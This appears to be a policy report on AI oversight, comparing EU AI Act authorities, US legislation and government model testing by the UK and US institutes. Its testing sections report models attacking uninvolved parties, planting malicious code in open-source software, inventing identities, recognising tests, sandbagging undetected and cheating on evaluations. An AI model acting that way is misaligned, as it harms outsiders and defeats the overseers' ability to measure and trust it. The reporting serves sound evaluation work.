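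The American sponsors promise more restraint. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes due process for companies and an emergency power limited to "serious and immediate danger". An American company could also go to court, which is a real difference from China. But a judge might take a year to overturn a refusal, and by then the model would have lost most of its value.

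Supporters can reply more convincingly by pointing out that the Trump administration already tests models under an unpublished framework with a classified threshold. Developers that depend on the government's goodwill can feel pressure without a formal order. A law with public criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would give officials more power, but it would also make abuse easier to prove.

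### Deciding what is too dangerous

The July bill used the number of calculations needed to train a model as its measure. That number is fairly easy to check, but it measures danger only indirectly, since a smaller model with better training can be more capable than a larger one. Testing what the model can do would measure danger more directly, but there is no agreement on which result should stop a release. Even Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, who supports FRONTIER, called AI "hard to measure" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He therefore favours competing independent verifiers over detailed rules in a statute.

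A badly set approval threshold could block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose developers submit 50 models and one is dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones would, on average, block 0.9 dangerous models and about 2.5 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of the models it blocked would be safe. Blocking them could still be worthwhile if the dangerous model might start an epidemic, but not if it might only write convincing spam.

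Without an agreed threshold for acceptable risk, experts could set one and revise it. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that, under the Great American AI Act, the American testing centre was to define acceptable risk with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. Supporters can add that developers face the same uncertainty at every launch, and that they have money at stake when they decide.

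China's tests show that a regulator can set precise pass marks, but meeting them may not show that a system is safe. A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate replies, but one correct answer about making a virus could be too many. Drug regulators don't use a single number for acceptable danger. They can accept harsher side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill because clinical trials give them a trusted way to measure both benefit and harm. AI regulators would have to make similar judgements before they had a comparable method.

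## Whether the authorities are independent and equipped

Supervision depends on officials who can rule against a company or their own government, and who have enough staff to determine when they should. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires member states to give them enough money, people and equipment. Governments disagree about what independence means, and few have published figures showing how well equipped their authorities are.

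### Ministers, agencies and the meaning of independence

The Act doesn't define independence. It could mean only that officials decide each case on the evidence, whoever they report to, or it could mean that nobody above them can tell them what to decide. Martini and Botta (2024) favour the stricter reading in *Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, a legal study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. In their view, no ministry may review whether an AI authority's decisions are lawful or sensible, or supervise how its staff do their jobs.

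On that reading, Hungary broke the Act when it made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority. Poland's government thought the same rule excluded its own digital minister from the role. Suppose the Hungarian minister has just given a grant to a start-up, and a trade union complains that the start-up's hiring tool discriminates. If the ministry closes the case, outsiders can't be sure that its officials judged the evidence fairly.

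The Act gives some support to Hungary's reading. Article 74(8) sets detailed conditions of independence for authorities that supervise AI in policing and the courts. Legislators would hardly have needed to add them if Article 70 already required every authority to be completely independent. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 70 requires.

Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, is slightly more independent of politics than a minister, but the prime minister appoints its director and can dismiss them. Martini and Botta judged Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, not independent enough. The BSI answers to the interior ministry, so their judgment doesn't automatically apply to ACN, although the concern is the same. An agency still offers some protection, because a prime minister who wants to stop an inspection must pressure or replace the director, which people may notice,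 whereas a minister in charge of inspections can just decide not to start one.

Independence can also come at the expense of experience. Martini and Botta compared four existing German bodies that could have taken the job:

| Candidate | Fully independent | Experience with product safety | Experience promoting innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Cartel Office | No | No | No |
| BSI | No | Yes | No |
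| Federal data protection commissioner | Yes | No | Partly |
| Federal Network Agency | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The only fully independent candidate to supervise AI in Germany had no experience with product safety. Martini and Botta recommended the Federal Network Agency, but considered it essential to make the agency more independent.

### Who supervises AI used by the police

When the police use face recognition, the state uses the system and also employs the inspectors who check it. For high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections, Article 74(8) therefore limits the choice of supervisor. A member state must appoint either a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions as one. Those conditions come from Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police:

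- The authority's members take instructions from nobody and hold no incompatible job.
- Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints them through a transparent procedure, normally for at least four years.
- They can lose their posts early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.
- The authority chooses its own staff and has a separate, public budget.

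A minister can't meet these conditions, because a prime minister can dismiss a minister for purely political reasons. Hungary would therefore need someone else to supervise police AI.

The members of Germany's chamber take no instructions, but the same three people also run the rest of the Federal Network Agency. They could stop the Federal Police from using a face recognition system and, a month later, need the government's support for the agency's budget or a contested decision on electricity grids. This dual role doesn't in itself breach the directive, but a data protection commissioner has no comparable second job.

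Data protection authorities wanted this role and much of the other supervision. Pinto's study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that the French and Polish authorities supported the European Data Protection Board's recommendation. The Board cited the authorities' independence and their legal and technical skills. Data protection authorities also already supervise how the police handle personal data, which covers much of what a face recognition system does. When Germany left its data protection authorities out, they jointly called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights".

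The German draft law excluded data protection authorities to remove supposed barriers to innovation, and described them as focusing mainly on fundamental rights. Martini and Botta argue that an AI authority must also promote innovation, for example by running a sandbox, and that this could conflict with a data protection authority's duty to protect personal data. They add that a federal commissioner would not give German companies a single supervisor, because state commissioners enforce data protection law against most companies.

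These arguments are reasonable for a firm that sells hiring software but much weaker for policing, where the main question is whether the state respects people's rights. There, the public may need a supervisor that focuses on little else. France reached a different conclusion from Germany and planned to make its data protection authority responsible for 15 areas of AI use.

In a June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked every government to show which national legal conditions made its choice of authority compatible with Article 74(8). It also asked how notifying authorities avoid conflicts of interest with the testing companies they approve, and how they separate the people who assess an applicant from those who decide on it. The answers would help to judge Germany's chamber and Cyprus's single commissioner, but governments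 don't appear to have published them.

### What an election can change

A government can also influence a public body by changing its mission. Evaluation institutes are especially vulnerable to this because most were not established by a law of their own. The British institute's remit stopped including bias and freedom of speech after Labour replaced the Conservative government that had founded it. The American institute, which began under President Biden, has been renamed twice under President Trump and reportedly had to stop publishing its reports on leading models.

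Because testers are scarce, a new government may have good reason to concentrate them on cyberattacks and biological weapons. But if an institute drops a subject after an election, nobody can track how models change in that area over the years, and developers may wonder which tests will still matter after the next election.

Market surveillance authorities have better protection. A Polish or Danish government can't remove discrimination from its authority's remit, because EU law put it there. The government can still cut the authority's budget or appoint a chair who will cause little trouble.

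Elections can also delay or stop the national law that most governments need to give an authority its powers. Germany's early election in 2025 delayed its law, and Denmark's election in March 2026 ended a bill.

### How many countries have named their authorities

Only Denmark and Lithuania had designated their authorities by law when the deadline passed on 2 August 2025, according to Pinto. Ten days earlier, 13 of the 27 member states hadn't announced any authority, and 21 had no bill before parliament. Pinto blames elections, slow parliaments and disputes over who should get which powers. Luxembourg's bill, introduced in December 2024, was still pending in June 2026.

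Later counts measure different things. Marcelin found eight entries on the Commission's list of single points of contact in March 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* names the same eight in late July.

The Future of Life Institute examined national laws, bills and announcements. In its June count, nine countries were clear cases, with both kinds of authority. Another 12 were partly clear, with a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. The remaining six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, had not designated any authority.

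Only five countries were both among the eight on the Commission's list and among the nine that had designated their authorities: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had designated their authorities but were not on the list. Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were listed before they had finished designating theirs. The list is useful for finding an official contact, but it is a poor measure of a country's progress.

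Since June, Germany and Poland have enacted their laws. By the Future of Life Institute's method, that makes at least 11 countries clear, ten partly clear and at most six unclear in early December 2026. The original nine clear countries have about a fifth of the EU's population, and the 11 have nearly half. Some governments are also doing more than passing laws. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 18 November governments exchanged experience of market surveillance and banned practices at the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act.

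Cabas Arráiz's database listed 72 individual bodies in 30 European countries by 1 September, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. Legal texts or other primary sources support 60 of the 72 entries. The database includes bodies missing from the Commission's lists, so it is a better guide to which ones a company might deal with. But it can't include every sector regulator, because Ireland's 15 authorities, the 17 in the French plan and the ten in the Dutch draft would alone total 42.

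| Date | Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Pinto | Member states that had announced no authority | 13 of 27 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | Contact points on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Member states with both kinds of authority | 9 clear, 12 partly clear, 6 unclear |
| Late July 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum | Contact points on the Commission's list | The same 8 |
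| 1 September 2026 | Cabas Arráiz | Individual bodies in 30 countries | 72 |

None of these figures shows whether an authority has anyone who can test an AI system, because a country with one empty office counts the same as a country with one well-staffed office.

### Where the figure of 2,000 comes from

The law firm CMS arrived at a much higher number. Its *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* also concludes that all member states had met their duty to tell the Commission who their authorities were.

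The figure of 2,000 appears to come from the Commission's lists of authorities that inspect ordinary products, in 38 categories. The lists include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Many of these offices will supervise AI, because an authority that inspects a regulated product normally supervises the AI in it too. But the categories also include crystal glass, tobacco and textile labels, which the product laws in Annex I of the AI Act do not cover. The 2,000 are therefore better understood as offices that might one day come across AI in their work than as authorities that governments have prepared to supervise it.

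Not every country complied. Euronews (2025) reported in September that the Commission had published some contact points but no list of authorities. Nine months later, six countries still hadn't designated any authorities.

CMS also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. Member states were late to name these bodies, but all 27 had done so by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. However, equality bodies now have to request a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, so they cannot request them where no such authority exists.

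### Denmark has supervisors, but not for every rule

A Danish law that took effect on 2 August 2025 made the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) the notifying authority, coordinating market surveillance authority and single point of contact. It also made the data protection authority and the court administration market surveillance authorities. Yet on 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) quoted the responsible ministry as saying that it was still working on naming supervisors.

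Both accounts can be true, because they concern different rules. B.T. was writing about the transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes, which had begun to apply four days earlier. Before the March election, the previous government had introduced a bill to set up supervision, but the bill lapsed when the election was held. The inspections the agency finished in September concerned banned practices. Most likely, the 2025 law lets Danish authorities enforce the bans, while the lapsed bill would have covered the later rules.

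Denmark therefore counts as a country that has designated authorities, and it has used them. But in August 2026 it had no supervisor for duties that already applied to every company in the country. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the parliamentary year beginning in October. Some of the other ten countries classed as "clear" may have similar gaps.

### Staff and budgets

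Governments rarely publish what they spend on AI supervision, and the available figures cover different things:

| Country | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €49 million a year | Estimated costs of federal, state and municipal authorities |
| Germany | 43 posts | Federal Network Agency only |
| Poland | Up to €5.5 million in 2027 | The new Commission's cost to the state budget |
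| Spain | €6.7 million for 2026–2028 | AESIA's agreements and outside services, not its whole budget |

Germany and Poland may plan fairly similar central spending per resident. The German federal share is €15.9 million a year, or about 19 cents per resident, compared with about 15 cents in Poland. Germany's full figure is about 59 cents, but it includes state inspectors of medical devices, lifts and other products, whose Polish counterparts are not in the Polish figure. These amounts are budget limits and forecasts from before the work began, so nobody yet knows what either country will spend.

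The 43 posts at the Federal Network Agency roughly match the staff of the AI Office's AI safety unit, which had around 40 people in October, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The German agency needs them for a very different job, which covers hiring tools, exam software and much else across the EU's largest economy. Whether 43 is enough depends on how many complaints arrive after December 2027, which no one can estimate well yet.

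Article 70(6) is supposed to provide better information by requiring member states to report on their authorities' staff and money, and assess whether these are adequate, by August 2025 and every two years after that. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready* that the Commission had sent them a detailed template for this self-assessment. A finance ministry that has underfunded an authority has little reason to admit it in such a report, though the authority itself might welcome the chance to ask for more money.

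The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules for hiring tools apply. If they reveal a staff shortage, a government will have little time to recruit. Comparable figures would still help, such as the number of staff who can design and run a test, because an authority with 40 lawyers has very different abilities from one with 40 engineers.

### The Commission could take states to court

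The European Commission warned that it might open infringement proceedings against countries that missed the deadline. Such proceedings begin with a letter of formal notice and can end at the EU's Court of Justice. Sixteen months after the deadline, there is no public sign that the Commission has sent such a letter over the AI Act.

The Commission acted much faster on the Digital Services Act, which required member states to appoint coordinators by 17 February 2024. According to Agence Europe, it sent formal notices on 24 April to Estonia, Poland and Slovakia, which hadn't appointed anyone, and to Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Portugal, which hadn't given their coordinators the necessary powers. If the Commission applied the same standard to the AI Act, it would have grounds to send notices to more than half of the member states.

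The Commission has never explained the difference. One possible reason is that it was asking the same governments to agree to postpone the high-risk rules, which made it hard to insist that they enforce those rules quickly. The standards were also late, so a government could answer that it wasn't the only one behind. In an open letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, 31 organisations called for "immediate and decisive action" from the Commission and warned that further delay endangered people's rights.

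Proceedings wouldn't necessarily produce working authorities soon. More than a year after its letters about the Digital Services Act, the Commission was still taking several countries to court. A government under pressure can also pass a short law that names an office but gives it no staff, which would raise the number of designated authorities without helping anyone who has a complaint.

### What a person with a complaint can do

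Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Suppose a Danish estate agent advertises flats with an unlabelled fake video of a famous actor praising the neighbourhood. A viewer who notices can't use the AI Office's complaint tool. The estate agent is a deployer, so the case would normally belong to a national authority, even if an American developer's chatbot had made the video.

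The viewer may have recourse under consumer law if the advertisement is misleading, and the actor may have a claim under data protection law. But either would have to show more than a missing label, which is all the AI Act would require.

The gap also hurts companies. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the industry association Dansk Industri pointed out that a firm can't postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year. It needs an authority that can tell it, for instance, how large the label on a video has to be. In Poland, a firm can get a binding answer to such questions for about €35.

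The delay will matter more to rejected job applicants from December 2027. If an applicant's country still had no authority, another country might examine the same hiring tool, and the provider might then correct it throughout the EU. But if the provider refused, nobody in the applicant's country could enforce the resulting ban.

Countries that still have no law are running out of time to finish inspections before the hiring rules begin. Denmark finished its first inspections about 13 months after its law took effect. If another country takes as long and its law takes effect in early 2027, it won't have finished any inspections when those rules begin. Poland was taking complaints less than four months after its president signed its law, but taking a complaint is much easier than testing the software behind it.

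## What government tests and inspections have found and changed

To achieve much, even a well-staffed authority has to find faults that would hurt someone, and someone then has to fix them. The evaluation institutes have tested models since 2023, so there are results to judge them by. Market surveillance authorities have far fewer results, because most of the rules they will enforce don't apply yet.

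### British tests of hacking skills

Much of what Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes concerns hacking. It builds practice networks, called *cyber ranges*, for models to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get through it. The American centre, then still called CAISI, used the same range and reported that a human expert would take about 20 hours (CAISI, 2026).

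An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of separate expert-level exercises and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, gentic.news reported.

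AISI left a weak path for models to find in its older cyber ranges, but not in its newest, Zero Energy. It spent five months building Zero Energy with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's two latest flagship models beat the range the first time AISI tested them on it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

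| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
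| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The results therefore show what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards, not what an ordinary customer can do.

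AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. This replacement took five months and was beaten at once, although supporters of the institutes argue that they can replace an outdated test quickly.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined two years of tests. Models could by then complete about half of the hacking tasks that a beginner in the profession can do, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In the spring of 2026, AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased.

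Britain's AISI also estimated in July 2026 that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so once a dangerous skill first appears, governments may have about half a year to prepare before it is beyond control.

AISI has also tested protections. In October 2026, it found that removing dangerous material from the training data works for open-weight protein models, but that further training may undo the protection.

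### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American centre, says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study Chinese models and publish the results. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the comparison covered 19 tests and that the researchers called their findings preliminary.

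The security results were the most useful to a business choosing a model. When testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI next examined Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable from China at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models by April 2026.

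In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. They compared it with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and with the leading closed models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest models, average |
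|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole cyber range in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, poorly protected network by itself. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Real companies may be harder targets, because the range had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

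The American centre has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag behind, since its tasks include strengthening American leadership in AI. NIST announced in February that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. The British institute took part in the Kimi K3 tests, which makes distortion there less likely. Britain estimates the gap at four to seven months, shorter than the American estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the British figure covers only hacking, while the American one covers several fields.

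Neither institute could make Moonshot change anything. They published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the model for download. The findings can still influence buyers. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps evaluate AI that American federal agencies are considering buying.

### What developers fixed

The clearest fixes date from 2025. In September, OpenAI announced that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the session. OpenAI said it had fixed both within one business day. Anthropic announced the same month that attacks devised by the two institutes had led it to rebuild part of its safeguards.

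Developers' accounts of these tests are more convincing than an institute's praise of its own work, because the developers had to admit that outsiders had found flaws they had missed. Developers still have some reason to praise government testers, since it helps them look cooperative.

The institutes' own figures are harder to interpret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, citing the annual report of the department that funds it. That figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the developers fixed. AISI also compared two models released six months apart. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find a reliable way around the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one's. The developers' own work contributed to this improvement, and AISI's advice may have too.

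### What OpenAI and AISI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delays to the company's own assessment of the model's hacking skills and to the Hugging Face incident, after which it paused some training for two weeks. The paper doesn't mention a government test as a reason, so the accident seems to have slowed the release more than official testing did.

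AISI tested Astra before the launch and found a serious fault, which OpenAI published in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When given difficult hacking exercises in a simulation, Astra sometimes attacked parties that weren't involved. It tried to slip malicious code into open-source software outside the exercise. To win the trust of its developers, Astra invented identities and contributed useful code first.

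Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. Even at the lower rate, someone running thousands of such tasks could expect a few attacks. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged research on AI safety.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September anyway, having concluded that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its task. In one OpenAI test, models could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a hard exercise. Sol attacked them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

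Both results can be correct, because the tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face incident, so it checked for a kind of failure the company already knew about. AISI looked for a different kind and found it. That finding is a good argument for outside testers, although it didn't stop the launch. OpenAI added monitoring meant to stop unauthorised actions, but attributed the change to its experience of using Astra internally.

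### Launches without a British test

Britain missed other models in September besides Claude Mythos 5.1. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, all three reportedly fell under the White House's request to keep new models from Britain until American officials had examined them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days.

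AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its launch, from 10 to 13 November. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The results supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached the company's highest risk level for hacking, so OpenAI had little reason to change its plans.

The results may matter more to potential victims, such as hospitals, which can reassess their defences without waiting for OpenAI or a new law. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling British organisations to do so immediately, Constantin reported.

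Politicians also listen to AISI. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work for more powerful systems. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a G-20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI's warning probably wasn't his only reason, because he had also seen evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

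### Inspections under the AI Act

No national authority in the EU appears to have fined a company, banned an AI system or ordered one withdrawn under the AI Act by early December 2026. Denmark's inspections in telemarketing and other industries are the only campaign known to have finished. The Polish Commission has announced its first inspections and is taking complaints.

The dates explain most of this. Authorities can't yet enforce the high-risk rules. The bans have applied since February 2025, but for most of that time many countries had no authority to enforce them. Inspectors also have to search for banned systems, because few respectable companies sell them openly. The transparency duties began only in August 2026, and four months is little time to receive a complaint, examine a system and hear the company's side.

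The lack of sanctions is therefore not evidence that companies obey the Act or that market surveillance fails. European authorities can act against AI when they have a rule to enforce, as they have done under older laws. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, days after asking the company how it used that data.

### What inspections of other products suggest

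Toys and refrigerators have been under market surveillance for decades, and their example shows what this kind of supervision can miss. It is only an analogy for AI, since a refrigerator doesn't change its behaviour after an update.

Breaches are common even where the rules are old and clear, as the 2026 check of online listings for childcare and gym products showed. The European Commission has estimated that 10% to 25% of products covered by EU rules on energy labels and efficient design don't comply. The European Court of Auditors examined those rules in 2020 and found that non-compliance was still a significant problem.

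These figures measure how many products break the rules, not what share of those products inspectors catch, which can be very small. Suppose 1,000 types of baby monitor are on sale and 150 are unsafe. An authority that tests 20 at random will find about three of the 150. If it uses complaints to choose what to test and half of its samples are unsafe, it will find ten, and the other 140 will stay on sale. When inspectors catch so few, inspections protect people mainly by making other manufacturers more careful.

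The Volkswagen diesel scandal is a closer parallel to AI. The company's software, installed in about 11 million cars worldwide, detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. European authorities approved the cars without noticing. Researchers in the United States found the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and American regulators made the fraud public in 2015.

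An undercover test of a hiring tool uses the same method as the researchers' road tests. It works less well if the model can distinguish a realistic test from real work.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, a private evaluator, also tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch. In 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of bad behaviour were weak evidence that it was safe.

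AISI had the opposite difficulty with the attacks on open-source software, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The 60 attacks are less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody will get hurt. But a model's belief that it is in a test offers little reassurance, because in earlier incidents other developers' models attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated.

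A model might also hide a skill. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that when it instructed Astra to do badly in evaluations on purpose, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra does this unprompted, but the result means that a low score on a dangerous task now needs more checking than it used to.

Scores can be too high as well. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench test, but OpenAI suspects that memorisation inflated the result. In one task Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one it remembered. The two institutes also used ExploitBench to compare Kimi K3 with its rivals, so part of the gap they measured could reflect what each model had memorised. Kimi K3 was also far behind on The Last Ones, which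 is a useful check on that comparison.

### Results that stay private

AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 but had mostly shared its results with government and the developers, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Outsiders can't tell whether the published evaluations are typical. An institute may prefer to publish its most striking findings, while a developer may prefer those it has already dealt with.

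Buyers can learn more from the US government about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones. Since the reported halt to its capability reports, the US centre has still published on Kimi K3 and listed a new item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

Even full publication wouldn't show whether testing makes releases safer. That would require comparing tested models with similar untested ones, but the institutes choose the most capable models, which are also the most likely to cause trouble. The 17 days without British access are a poor natural experiment, because only three launches are known to have been affected and American officials wanted to review those models themselves.

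### When a test harms outsiders

During one of AISI's hacking tests, AI agents went beyond their task in a small number of runs and took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain. AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest hacking tests.

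AISI resumed most of its work around 1 October, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre helped with these changes. The pause had a drawback, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during it.

AISI's test of Astra's behaviour used other AI models to simulate the outside world, so no attack could reach a real developer. But this kind of simulation leaves in the sort of mistakes that Astra detected. A more realistic test would be harder to recognise as a test, but if it needed a live internet connection, it could put real people at risk again.

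## Whether a test in one country can count in another

When Britain's institute tests a model, officials in Tokyo or Madrid may want to use the result instead of repeating the work. The countries' methods must then be similar enough that the same model would score about the same in both places. The officials also have to trust the people who ran the test. If the result is to have legal effect, such as permission to sell a product, a law or treaty must provide for it.

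Governments can share test methods, accept each other's certificates or trust each other's assessors without doing all three. Laboratories in two countries may use identical methods even though neither country accepts the other's certificates, and a country may have to accept a certificate from an assessor it doesn't trust.

### Ten members and a new name

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is mainly concerned with comparable methods. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to align governments' work and build the scientific basis for safe and trustworthy AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China isn't a member, though the American centre often tests Chinese models.

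France is the only EU country with its own seat. The AI Office represents the EU because it supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states. It also supplies testers and was one of three members that ran hacking tests in a 2025 exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). France takes part through INESIA, which also works on national security, a field the EU treaties leave to the member states.

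In December 2025 the members took the word "safety" out of the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust the foundation of progress. Two months later, NIST announced that the American centre wanted the Network to advance technical practices that promote innovation.

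The Network had never issued verdicts on which models are safe, and its first joint test, a year before the renaming, was already about methods. Anyone who hoped for such verdicts can still read the new name as a retreat, since members that agree only on how to measure a danger can disagree about whether it matters. But work on safety questions has continued since the renaming, with Singapore and South Korea testing whether AI agents leak private data.

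### The same test with different scores

Members have run three joint exercises, and Singapore and South Korea later ran one of their own.

| When | Who ran the tests | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, performance in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
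| Mid-2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, AI Office and Australia for hacking | Two unnamed models in each part | AI agents, with the fraud and leak tasks in nine languages |
| June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Three unnamed models | Data leaks by agents in 12 everyday tasks |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same set of school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States' (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The testers shared their code, read each other's logs and found that the gap came from how their software picked the answer out of the model's text, and from how much the model could write before the software cut it off. A marking program set to look for "1200", for instance, may reject "1,200". After the testers fixed the problem,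 the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

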